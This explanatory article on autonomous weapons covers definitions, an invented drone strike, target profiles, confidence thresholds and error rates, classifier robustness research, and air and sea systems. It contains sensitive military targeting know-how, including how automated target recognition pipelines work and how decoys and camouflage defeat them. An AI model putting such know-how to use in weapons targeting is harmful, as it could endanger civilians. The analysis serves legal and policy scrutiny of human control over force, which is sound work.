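# Algorithmically piloted unmanned systems and human control over lethal force

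## Remote piloting, machine targeting and the people involved

Unmanned weapons are armed aircraft, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles that carry no crew. In a remotely piloted system, a person directs both the movement and the weapons over a communications link, sometimes from another continent. In an algorithmically piloted system, software directs the movement and may also choose the targets. The machine is an autonomous weapon system if, once someone has activated it, it selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human approval or intervention. Diplomats in Geneva use the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" and have negotiated their own definition.

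The definition given here is close to those in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American armed forces, and in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to qualify. The ICRC's definition covers a good deal of old equipment: landmines, which may be triggered by just a spring under a pressure plate, guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, protection systems that do the same for tanks, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive on a target. The American directive excludes mines.

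According to the ICRC, armed forces have so far used most of these weapons mainly against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. In almost all cases, it says, an operator watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to write special treaties. The ICRC expects these limits to weaken because armies are now investing in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons for a wider range of targets.

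### Four tasks under one word

The word "autonomous" covers four distinct tasks: moving the vehicle, navigating, choosing a target and applying force. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, call these mobility, navigation, targeting and trigger, and point out that engineers can automate each one separately. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers itself, and sometimes navigates, but a person picks its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun, uses motion detectors to pick out targets, but a person controls the trigger. Neither is an autonomous weapon system in the sense above, because a person chooses the munition's target and decides when the sentry gun fires.

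A drone can fly itself from launch to impact while a person chooses everything it hits. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons therefore excludes any weapon in which software only navigates, or only locks on to a target that a person has already chosen. Target lock keeps the weapon following that target even if the radio link fails, so from the ground it may look as if the weapon is selecting targets on its own.

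The same machine can also count as autonomous or not, depending partly on how it is operated. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and carry out a whole mission, and Anduril has marketed them with an operator who only supervises. But in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision once the drone has found a possible target. An engineer could not confirm the manufacturer's claim by examining the drone, because the restriction lies partly in the operating procedure.

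### One attack, followed twice

Three roles matter in this section. The commander authorises the attack and sets its limits. The operator launches the weapon, supervises it or can stop it during the mission. The designer, in practice, is a team and perhaps several companies. They build, train and test the system, and so determine what it can recognise and the level of certainty it requires.

Suppose that scouts report an enemy armoured carrier on a road near a village. The case is invented, and so are the times.

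At 14:00 the commander authorises an attack on the carrier with a remotely piloted drone. The crew launch it at 14:05 and have the road on camera by 14:20. At 14:22 they find the carrier and see that its hatches are shut, nobody aboard is trying to surrender, and a farm lorry is driving just ahead of it. They tell the commander about the lorry and wait. The lorry turns off at 14:26, and the operator fires at 14:27. The operator therefore makes the last human decision seconds before the explosion, while looking at the vehicle. The crew may still be wrong, because the picture may be poor or the carrier may be full of wounded. But they know which vehicle they are about to hit, where it is and what is near it, and the commander knows what they have reported. The designer supplied the camera and flight controls but had no part in choosing the target.

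Software could instead carry out the task. At 14:00 the commander authorises a search for armoured carriers as a class, within a four-by-three-kilometre rectangle around the road. The search must end by 14:45, and only one attack is allowed. The operator enters these limits and activates the drone at 14:05, after which it has no radio link. It reaches the rectangle at 14:20. At 14:22 its sensors detect a tracked shape under some trees, but the match with the stored description is too weak and the drone flies on. At 14:27 a second object matches strongly enough, and the drone attacks it.

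Nobody on the attacking side knows at 14:27 that the strike is happening. The commander knows that something resembling a carrier, somewhere in an area of twelve square kilometres, may be hit before 14:45. The operator also knows the launch time. The designer knows how the system performed in tests but has never heard of the village. The object may be the carrier that the scouts saw, but it may equally be another carrier, one whose crew were climbing out with their hands up, or a tracked farm machine that the tests never included. The last human decision was made at 14:05, twenty-two minutes before the strike, and it concerned a type of vehicle in an area.

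*Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, distinguishes applying force to a "where and when", as in the first attack, from applying it to a "what", as in the second. Guns, shells and ordinary bombs belong with the first attack, no matter how much a computer helps with the aiming, because a person has decided where and when force should fall. In the second attack, the arrival of a matching object determines the place and time. Neil Davison, an adviser at the ICRC, likewise says in the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim, rather than the user, sets off the strike.

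The Pentagon draws nearly the same distinction. Under its directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. The commander in the second attack named a class, so the drone counts as autonomous. The distinction is not always clear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted by reconnaissance twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, a semi-autonomous weapon could do almost exactly what an autonomous one does, and the two would differ only in how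 the commander described the target before launch.

### Who sets the targeting conditions

The drone in the second attack could strike only when its targeting conditions (the target profile, the confidence threshold and the mission parameters) were all met at the same time.

The target profile is the stored description that the system compares with its sensor readings. It may consist of a weight, a radar signal, a sound, a heat pattern or a class of image. Article 36 explains the idea with landmines. A common anti-personnel mine is intended for soldiers, but it explodes when more than about ten kilograms presses on it, so children and goats also fit its profile. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but it still cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. The things people mean to hit never entirely match the things that fit the profile. A tight profile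 will cause the weapon to pass over real targets whose signals come out slightly wrong, while a loose one will cause it to strike other things, which somebody must then keep out of its way.

The confidence threshold is how strong a match the system requires before it treats an object as a target. Mission parameters limit the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks for a single use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* summarises a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that lists such limits among the controls that together keep people in charge of force. The US Department of Defense directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator.

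This makes "the designer of the targeting conditions" an ambiguous phrase. In the invented attack, engineers decided what counts as an armoured carrier, possibly years before the war. On the afternoon of the attack, the commander set the rectangle, the forty-five minutes and the single attack. Both contributions were necessary, because the profile alone would fit carriers anywhere, including those of the commander's own side, and the rectangle alone doesn't identify a target. The claim that control over an autonomous weapon lies with whoever designed its conditions is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it means the engineers, who knew the software, or the commander, who knew the valley.

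Each also needs some of the other's knowledge. Article 36 describes a system whose target profile is the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander who wants to attack armoured vehicles, and does not realise how wide the profile is, may send the system into an area full of civilian traffic. Even if the mission parameters were exactly as he wished, they would not protect the civilians there.

### In, on and out of the loop

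Writers classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the attack. The remote crew in the first attack were in the loop. In the second attack, everyone was out of it from launch. Putting the operator on the loop would require keeping the radio link, showing him the object at 14:26 and giving him, say, ten seconds to press a stop button. Like the crew in the first attack, he would then know which vehicle the drone was about to hit, but the attack would go ahead if he hesitated.

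Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. As the Altius drones show, these labels describe how a weapon is used better than they describe the weapon itself. They also give little indication of how attentive the operator is. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a statement in which American diplomats told the expert group in Geneva that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the system recommends a strike exercises little judgement, if any, although he is formally in the loop.

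The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that standard. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists this belief among the myths about the directive. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within ninety days, so the wording may change.

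### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all these weapons, whether a person or software steers them. Three of its rules come up repeatedly in the debate over their use.

The first is distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at soldiers and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they are wounded or surrender. Status can therefore change within minutes, and it may depend on a person's reasons. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, whose legal position depends on whether he wants to sell them or help the enemy. Objects differ too, since a warship is by nature a military objective and remains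 one, while a lorry becomes one only through its use. Because a target profile stays the same while status changes, the ICRC thinks it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people, or against objects that are not military by nature. Even an armoured carrier, which is about the most favourable case on land, presents a problem if its crew is surrendering.

Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not launch an attack if he must expect it to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. There is no formula for what is excessive, so someone has to weigh the expected harm against the advantage. In the first attack, the crew and the commander could weigh one carrier against one farm lorry at 14:22, with both on the screen. In the second, the commander had to make that judgement at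 14:00 for every spot in the rectangle where a carrier might appear, and for whoever might be there over the next three quarters of an hour.

Precautions are practical steps that help attackers follow the other two rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive. The remote crew took a precaution when they waited for the lorry to turn off. In the second attack, the link was gone and nobody could wait or call the attack off, so planners had to build every precaution into the profile and the parameters beforehand. Setting a smaller rectangle, shortening the search or sending a different weapon would each have been a precaution.

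### Who decides to kill

At 14:27 in the remote attack, the operator and the commander together make the decision to kill. In the software attack, it is harder to say which of these people, if any, makes that decision, because there is a problem with naming each candidate.

The operator was the last person to touch the weapon, but the commander chose the limits he entered. The ICRC attributes the decision to attack to commanders and other users. It rejects the idea that the machine makes a decision at all and holds that a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. On its reading, each strike is an attack that begins when the weapon is activated, so the people who activate it must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike it could make would be lawful. The ICRC concedes that views differ on when an attack begins. Its reading has the merit of always making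 someone answerable, but the ICRC acknowledges in the same paper that users will probably not know which person or object will trigger a strike. Philosophers have not settled whether a person can decide to kill people without knowing who they are, where they are or whether anyone will be killed at all, though the law can settle the question for its own purposes.

The American delegation in Geneva argued that people can exercise judgement through automation, and Firlej and Taeihagh find that US policy includes "control-by-design" alongside direct control by an operator. Grounded Curiosity disagrees, arguing that nothing people contribute at earlier stages can replace control during use, which requires the user to understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate. Campaigners and many governments call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had long promoted. The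 debate over such control is largely about how much of this understanding is enough and who must have it.

Nobody may have decided to attack a particular vehicle, either. The designer defined what a carrier looks like, the commander chose the search area, and the operator activated the system before the vehicle entered that area.

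## How software applies a targeting condition

The drone in the invented attack reached its search area at 14:20 and struck at 14:27. In those seven minutes, its software carried out six steps: detection, classification, comparison with the confidence threshold, a check against the mission parameters, tracking and engagement. Engineers sometimes merge steps or change their order, and the steps can run on different machines. Article 36 (2024) notes that the same armed drone can strike a target under an operator's control or on instructions from a separate computer and sensor system.

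### From sensor reading to attack

Detection separates objects from background. The software receives a camera image, a thermal image or a radar return and marks the places where something might be. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures of the ground from radio echoes by day or night and in nearly any weather, has long been used for this. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic design, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993. A quick first pass discards ground that obviously holds no target, and a more careful second pass removes natural clutter that resembles one. Classification works only on what is left, so an object discarded in the first pass will never be classified as a target, even if it would have matched well. The designer determines this outcome by choosing the sensor and setting how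 faint a return the software may ignore. The commander also influences it, for example by sending the drone over woodland rather than open fields.

Classification assigns each detected object to a class. Many current systems use a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Designers feed it labelled example pictures and adjust the values until its outputs match the labels. *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, 2022) describes the usual output as one score per class, scaled to form a probability distribution, so the scores add up to 1. Unless the designer has provided a class for everything else, a tracked farm machine that fits none of the listed classes still receives scores for "tank", "carrier" and "lorry" that add up to 1. The designer chooses both the classes and the examples, though governments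 could narrow that choice. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, which would allow designers to store fewer profiles.

The software then compares the score for the permitted class with the confidence threshold. Engineers call scores "calibrated" if they match how often the predictions are correct. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example that about 60% of predictions with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct. Without calibration, an engineer cannot infer from a threshold of 0.9 how often the software will be right. If the engineer who chose the threshold had set it slightly lower, the drone in the invented attack would have struck the shape under the trees at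 14:22, and the object that it hit at 14:27 would have survived.

The software then applies the commander's limits. It checks that the object is inside the rectangle, that the time is before 14:45, that the commander permitted this class of object, and that the one permitted attack is still available. Software does this arithmetic very well, but the result depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. If jamming shifts that estimate by a kilometre, the rectangle shifts with it. The check also covers only limits that somebody has put into numbers, so an instruction to stay away from the school has no effect until a person marks the school on the map.

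Tracking links one picture to the next, so that the drone approaches the same object that passed the earlier steps. The designer decided how long the software may lose sight of the object before it gives up, and whether it repeats the classification during the approach. If it classifies the object only once, nothing that happens during the approach can change the result, even if a crew climbs out with their hands up. At the last step, engagement, the drone dives or releases its weapon. The designer decided whether a late reading can still abort the attack, and the commander determined the blast radius by choosing the weapon. The operator affected the attack through when he launched the drone and how accurately he typed.

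Every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have such a set of conditions. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy in weapons*, Moyes (2019) calls these conditions a technical necessity and adds that operators rely on them to understand what a system can do.

### Following, searching and listening

A weapon with target lock needs only the last two steps. A person marks an object on the screen, and the software then finds the most similar patch in each new picture and steers towards it. The software needs no stored description of an armoured carrier, because the person has already detected and classified the object and judged whether the match was good enough. Drone crews in Ukraine use target lock when jamming cuts their link to the drone.

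Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares target lock with an arrow whose stabilisers return it to the path its archer chose. In her view, the arrow operates in accordance with human intent even though no human controls it in flight, and so do cruise missiles and loitering munitions that hold to a human-selected target. The lock may still slip to a neighbouring object when two vehicles pass each other or one disappears behind a house. It may also stay on the right object while the situation changes, for example when a bus pulls up beside the target after the link has failed. Bombs and shells have always carried this second risk, which grows with the time between the human choice and the impact. That time is usually short with target lock.

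A drone that searches for a class of object, like the one in the invented attack, needs all six steps. Its profile amounts to a summary of the examples the designer supplied, and nobody can read it as a list of features. The designer may believe that the network recognises carriers by their hull and tracks, even though it has partly learned to recognise the muddy training ground in the photographs.

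Other weapons detect a radar's transmissions with a receiver, and software compares their frequency and rhythm with a stored library. Radar imaging, by contrast, uses the attacker's own radar to make a picture. A signal profile is easier to defend than an image class because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, and the designer can state the profile in numbers that a lawyer or commander could check. But the signal identifies only the transmitter. A radar on a hospital roof gives off the same pulses as one in an empty field, and so does a radar of the same model that belongs to a neutral country or to the attacker's allies. The enemy can also prevent a match by switching the radar off, or cause a false one with a cheap transmitter that imitates it. Analysts and designers fill the library, while the commander chooses which entries to use and where.

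### The threshold and the place

For weapons that search for targets, the share of wrong attacks depends on both the threshold and how common real targets are. In an invented example, an area holds 1,000 objects that the sensors can detect, of which 20 are lawful targets. At a low threshold, the software accepts 90% of the targets and 2% of everything else, so it selects 18 targets and about 20 other objects, and only 48% of its selections are right. A high threshold accepts 70% of the targets and 0.2% of the rest, which raises the share of right selections to 88%. If the commander then sends the same drone, still at the high threshold, to an area where only 2 objects in 1,000 are targets, that share falls to about 41%.

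| Targets among 1,000 objects | Threshold | Targets selected | Other objects selected | Selections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Low | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| 20 | High | 14 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 2 | Low | 1.8 | 20.0 | 8% |
| 2 | High | 1.4 | 2.0 | 41% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference. The odds that a selection is right equal the odds that a random object in the area is a target, multiplied by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. The designer fixes that ratio, which is 90 to 2, or 45, at the low threshold and 70 to 0.2, or 350, at the high one. The commander fixes the odds for a random object by choosing the area, and these are 1 to 49 in the first area and 1 to 499 in the second. At the high threshold, the odds of a right selection are therefore about 7 to 1 in the first area and 0.7 to 1 in the second. The error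 rate depends on both people's choices. For 88% of selections to be right in the second area too, the designer would have to cut wrong acceptances by another factor of ten without losing any more targets.

In the second area, more than half of attacks would go wrong, even though the system wrongly accepts only one object in 500. A commander who reads that figure may well think it means one attack in 500 will go wrong. The commander also rarely knows how many targets are in the area. If the carriers drove off at 14:15, no targets remain, and every selection after that is an error at any threshold. The limit of one attack caps the number of mistakes but does not make that attack more likely to be right.

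In the first area, the high threshold misses 6 of the 20 targets, while the low threshold misses 2. A missed air-defence battery may shoot down the next aircraft, so the high threshold is not simply better. Choosing a threshold means weighing wrong attacks against missed targets, and an engineer who sets it in advance does this before anyone has planned the battles in which it will be used.

The calculation makes the system look better than it is in two ways. It counts selecting a carrier with a surrendering crew as correct if the software cannot detect the surrender. It also treats the 2% as a property of the software, when it is an average over the objects in the test. If the software accepts one tractor in five as a target but no sheep, the figure will be low on a hill pasture and far higher at harvest time, when tractors are in the fields.

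### When the place differs from the test

Designers measure acceptance rates on a finite set of pictures, but the field can produce an essentially unlimited variety. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about military image classifiers, and its results illustrate it. The team, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran one classifier on vehicles cut out of three public videos from Ukraine. It identified the type of vehicle correctly in 81% of cases in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, depending on the quality of the footage. The model was a general-purpose one with no special training, and the test used only 289 images, so the figures don't show how a finished weapon would perform. But a designer who had tested only on the first two videos could not have predicted from those results how much lower the accuracy would be on the third.

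Camouflage has a similar effect even at close range. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines naming the object correctly with drawing an accurate box around it. The score fell from 86.6 on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special coatings, though a person could still see most of these vehicles clearly. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. This matters because the types include the Leopard 2 and the T-90, tanks that may be on opposite sides.

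The same researchers partly remedied this by using image-generating software to add camouflage to the training pictures, which raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9. Plain black bars alone raised it to 62.6, so a good part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. The remedy works only for disguises that the designer has thought of and can imitate. The image generator drew foliage well but multi-spectral camouflage badly, and the detector's score on multi-spectral camouflage did not improve. Stein and her colleagues tested a single detector on only 303 camouflaged pictures, so camouflage may lower other systems' scores by more or less.

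Distance makes detection less reliable. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The research group includes the arms makers Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt. The detectors only had to identify a "person" or "vehicle", without separating tanks from cars. None reached an average precision of 30%, and on small objects seen from the air none exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. Some of the lost points reflect harmless errors, such as drawing a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel. Still, the results suggest that turning a free civilian detector into a reliable weapon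 would be difficult. None of the detectors had received special military training, which the group concludes is still essential.

Radar images have the same problem, because a vehicle looks different when the radar or the surroundings change. The 2026 paper *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* warns that recognition models trained on simulated radar images generalize poorly to real measurements. Designers often have little else to train on, because enemy vehicles are rarely available to measure.

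The most careful research on weather concerns self-driving cars. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies in which researchers tuned thresholds on familiar data and then applied them in changed conditions. In one, the detector erred mostly by missing objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detector less accurate. Neither method guarantees a particular rate of misses in the new conditions. For a weapon, overlooking a carrier may be safer than a false detection, because the carrier survives, but overlooking civilians is dangerous if the weapon must detect them in order to break off an attack.

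Unlike fog, an enemy who practises deception looks for the software's weak spots. Test figures are averages over objects that nobody had arranged to fool the software. An enemy who learns the target profile can make a decoy match it or disguise a real launcher so that it doesn't, and the commander can then learn very little from the average. Devitt considers a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If the enemy cuts off the last two, she suggests, the drone may no longer have enough justification to strike and may have to withdraw. The rule for withdrawing is also a targeting condition, and a designer has to write it into the software beforehand.

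### Calling in a person when confidence is low

If the software is sometimes unreliable, it could at least hand the doubtful cases to a person. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, writing at the US Army War College and in their own names, worry that in a large war, satellites and image recognition might find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts could check them. They propose a controller that sets, for each possible target, how many stages of the targeting process a person must verify.

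The controller uses the software's confidence in its classification and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a knob. Each input can be low, moderate or high, so there are nine combinations, each with its own rule. The controller requires the most human involvement when confidence and tolerance are both low, and the least when both are high. It uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories, so that a tiny change in the score does not abruptly change the outcome.

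In the worked example, the commander's tolerance is 33 out of 100, which counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and the confidence is 66, which counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule outputs a level of involvement, with 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum, and the controller averages the four. If three rules output moderate and one outputs maximum, the average is 0.625, which is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the target goes through the moderate procedure.

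Under the maximum procedure, a person verifies the output of every stage. Under the minimum procedure, software finds the target, chooses the weapon and estimates the danger to civilians and friendly troops, and nobody checks its work until the end. The moderate procedure works the same way, except that a person steps in if the software's confidence or risk assessment fails to meet a strict threshold. In all three, an officer makes the final decision to fire, so a human stays in the loop and the result is not an autonomous weapon system.

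Lowrance and colleagues present the design and the sample calculation but leave experiments to later work, so it is not yet known whether the controller would save time or catch the errors that matter. The design treats the final officer as a failsafe, but under the minimum procedure that officer receives a file that no person has checked, and people do not always question what a machine recommends. The controller cannot correct for targets that the software missed, because these have no score. Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge this and want analysts to spot-check raw images. The two inputs also leave out how rare targets are in the area, which made the difference between 88% and 41% in the invented example, although the controller could take further inputs.

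Above all, the scheme depends on confidence falling when accuracy falls. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested this on civilian pictures in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some members of each, then showed them members left out of training. In the largest test, one widely used network's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. When they instead degraded familiar pictures until accuracy fell by the same amount, confidence fell further, by an average of 17.3 points across four sets of pictures, compared with 9.9 points for the unfamiliar members. Recalibration narrowed the gap but did not close it.

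Testing would be needed to show whether military classifiers behave the same way. If they do, the controller would request help more readily in fog than when the enemy fields a new version of a familiar vehicle. The new version would more often pass with a high score and little checking. Su and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but report that pretraining on a large image collection reduced the overconfidence without eliminating it.

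Lowrance and colleagues introduced the knob because commanders would find it hard to relate a confidence threshold to the risk they are willing to take. But a commander who sets the knob to "high" still does not learn how many wrong targets he has accepted. The designer's rules translate his attitude to risk into a procedure, and the error rate still depends on the area.

### Learning during the mission

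Engineers could also let the software adapt to new conditions during flight. In the invented attack, the drone might treat each vehicle it passes as a further example and adjust its stored profile of a carrier. By 14:27 the profile could be broader than the one the commander relied on at 14:00, and no tester would have examined it. The rectangle and the deadline would still hold, but the drone would be applying conditions the commander had not approved. Because nobody tells the software which of its guesses were right, it may also treat an early mistake as a correct example and base later adjustments on it. The ICRC wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, and a system that changes its own profile in flight is an obvious candidate for such a ban.

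Retraining between missions is easier to justify. Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts collect missed targets and false detections, label them and use them to update the classifier. This way, people supply the correct answers, and testers can check the new version before anyone relies on it. Someone still has to tell commanders about the update, because earlier test results apply only to the previous version.

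The same paper also suggests replacing the controller's fixed rules with a system that learns when to involve people. The system would receive a reward or a penalty depending on whether a person had to correct its earlier decisions. If it kept learning in use, the amount of human checking would change over time, and not necessarily for good reasons. The system could not distinguish an officer who makes few corrections because he is overworked from one who finds nothing to correct, and it would send both fewer cases to check.

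## Air, surface, undersea, space and cyber systems compared

The planners of the invented attack chose to fly their drone without a radio link. Under the sea they would have had little choice, because seawater absorbs radio waves. The operating environment considerably affects a person's influence after launch, the time the machine spends without human contact, the kind of target profile it can use, the bystanders it may encounter and the chance of recalling it.

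The evidence about these systems is uneven. Outsiders have watched some of them in use or taken them apart afterwards. For others, the only evidence comes from governments that want to impress their enemies or companies that want to sell the systems.

### Air

The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper may sit on another continent and control it through a satellite. A relay satellite that stays above one spot on the equator is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up and come down. Sending the picture to the crew and a command back to the aircraft therefore takes about half a second, in which a lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves about eight metres. Video processing and the crew's reactions add to the delay.

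According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeping one such aircraft on station around the clock takes about 200 people and a continuous high-bandwidth link. Commanders can shorten the delay by moving the pilots forward and using direct radio, but this puts them within the enemy's reach. In 2009 Iraqi insurgents tapped the video feed of a Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, and the Air Force later encrypted its links. If the link breaks, the aircraft follows a lost-link procedure, a set of rules that a designer wrote and that does not include attacking. It may fly a triangular pattern until its fuel runs low and then return to base.

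The Harpy, a loitering munition from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can attack without a communications link. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, it patrols an assigned area and dives on any hostile radar that becomes active nearby. IAI advertises that armed forces can launch it without knowing where the target is. The commander therefore chooses an area and a type of transmitter, but the specific target depends on which enemy crew turns on its radar. The weapon can be useful even if it never dives, because a crew that fears it may leave its radar off.

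IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" in its sales brochure *HARPY NG* (2025). Defense Update describes it the same way, but trade publications often rely on information from manufacturers, so this may not be independent confirmation. The claim of autonomy is still believable because matching a radar signal against a stored library is old technology. IAI also claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but a brochure is poor evidence for that, and even an accurate record of destroyed radars would not show how often the weapon hit something else. People also decide beforehand which radars count as "hostile", since the signal identifies only the transmitter.

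A smaller version, the Mini Harpy, adds a camera and a heat sensor so that it can also attack targets that do not transmit. In *MINI HARPY* (2025), IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". This claim is far bolder than the one about radars, and publicly available detectors did poorly on military footage, so a buyer would want to see test results for each type of target. IAI sells the Mini Harpy with both a fully autonomous mode and one that keeps a person in the loop. As with the Altius drones, an investigator examining the wreckage might not be able to tell which mode the crew had used.

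Air forces are also building uncrewed aircraft to accompany crewed fighters. The fighter pilot gives the uncrewed wingman a task, and its software works out how to fly it. The link between the two aircraft can be short and fast because they are close together, though an enemy can still jam it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the pilot as "on the loop", but that applies to the flying. A pilot or mission commander would still have to verify and consent to any use of weapons, so a human would be in the loop for the decision to kill.

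The magazine also describes a scheme that rates an aircraft's autonomy from one to five, with separate ratings for flying and navigating, for mission tasks such as using sensors and weapons, and for teamwork. A wingman could score five for flying and one for mission tasks. At levels four and five, the aircraft behaves logically but not always predictably, which a pilot can tolerate much more easily when it is choosing a route than when it is choosing a target.

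Most tests of these aircraft have focused on flying. In 2021, two American drones running the Air Force's Skyborg software stayed inside their permitted airspace, responded to navigation commands and manoeuvred together. Another program beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Two American prototypes built for the wingman role, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. In December of that year, an MQ-28, which Boeing developed in Australia, destroyed a target drone with a missile after an operator aboard a crewed radar aircraft authorised the shot. The test did not settle what a wingman should do if the link fails after authorisation and a civilian airliner then comes into view.

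### Surface

A small attack boat usually has a camera, a radio or satellite link and an operator who steers it into its target. Ukraine has used such boats against the Russian navy. The link is much like an aerial drone's, and a person likewise chooses the target. Many uncrewed boats can exceed 40 knots, or about 20 metres a second, according to *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, 2025), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). At that speed a boat covers its last kilometre in about 50 seconds. An operator who loses the camera feed then has little time to get it back, which gives designers a reason to add target lock.

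García García and her colleagues searched public sources from 2019 to 2024 and found 60 programmes for uncrewed surface and underwater craft in 17 countries. Almost half of the craft are armed or could be. The researchers also verified 43 attacks, of which one took place in 2019 and at least 22 in 2024. They left out reports they could not confirm, so the real number is probably higher. The count includes attacks by armed uncrewed craft whether a person or a machine chose the target, so it does not measure autonomy. *From technology to law*, a legal study of these craft, uses "sea drone" for machines that operate with limited human involvement or none, so the label does not show how autonomous a craft is either.

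Some experts have expected fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea because it is relatively empty. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), UNIDIR warned that strategically important parts of the sea, such as the Red Sea, are often crowded. The later count supports this, since all but two of the 43 attacks took place in the Black Sea or the Red Sea, which both carry heavy merchant traffic. The average density of shipping across the world's oceans is therefore a poor guide to how many civilian ships a weapon will meet.

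Larger vessels can spend weeks at sea without a crew. The American Sea Hunter programme set out to build a ship that could follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for several months. Its software had to comply with the rules for safe navigation, keep the ship's systems running and respond to an opponent trying to get away. The prototype later sailed from California to Hawaii and back with almost nobody aboard. That voyage demonstrated navigation and endurance but involved no attacks. A navy could arm such a vessel and still require a person to approve each shot over a satellite link. If the link failed for a day, the vessel could continue its patrol without firing.

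A target profile for an enemy warship can include its radar transmissions, radar echoes and outline. UNIDIR points out that even after a lawful attack, the law requires vessels to search for and help wounded and shipwrecked people, and a small uncrewed boat can do very little for them. A navy might reply that the boat is a weapon rather than a vessel. UNIDIR considers this classification crucial because it determines which rules apply.

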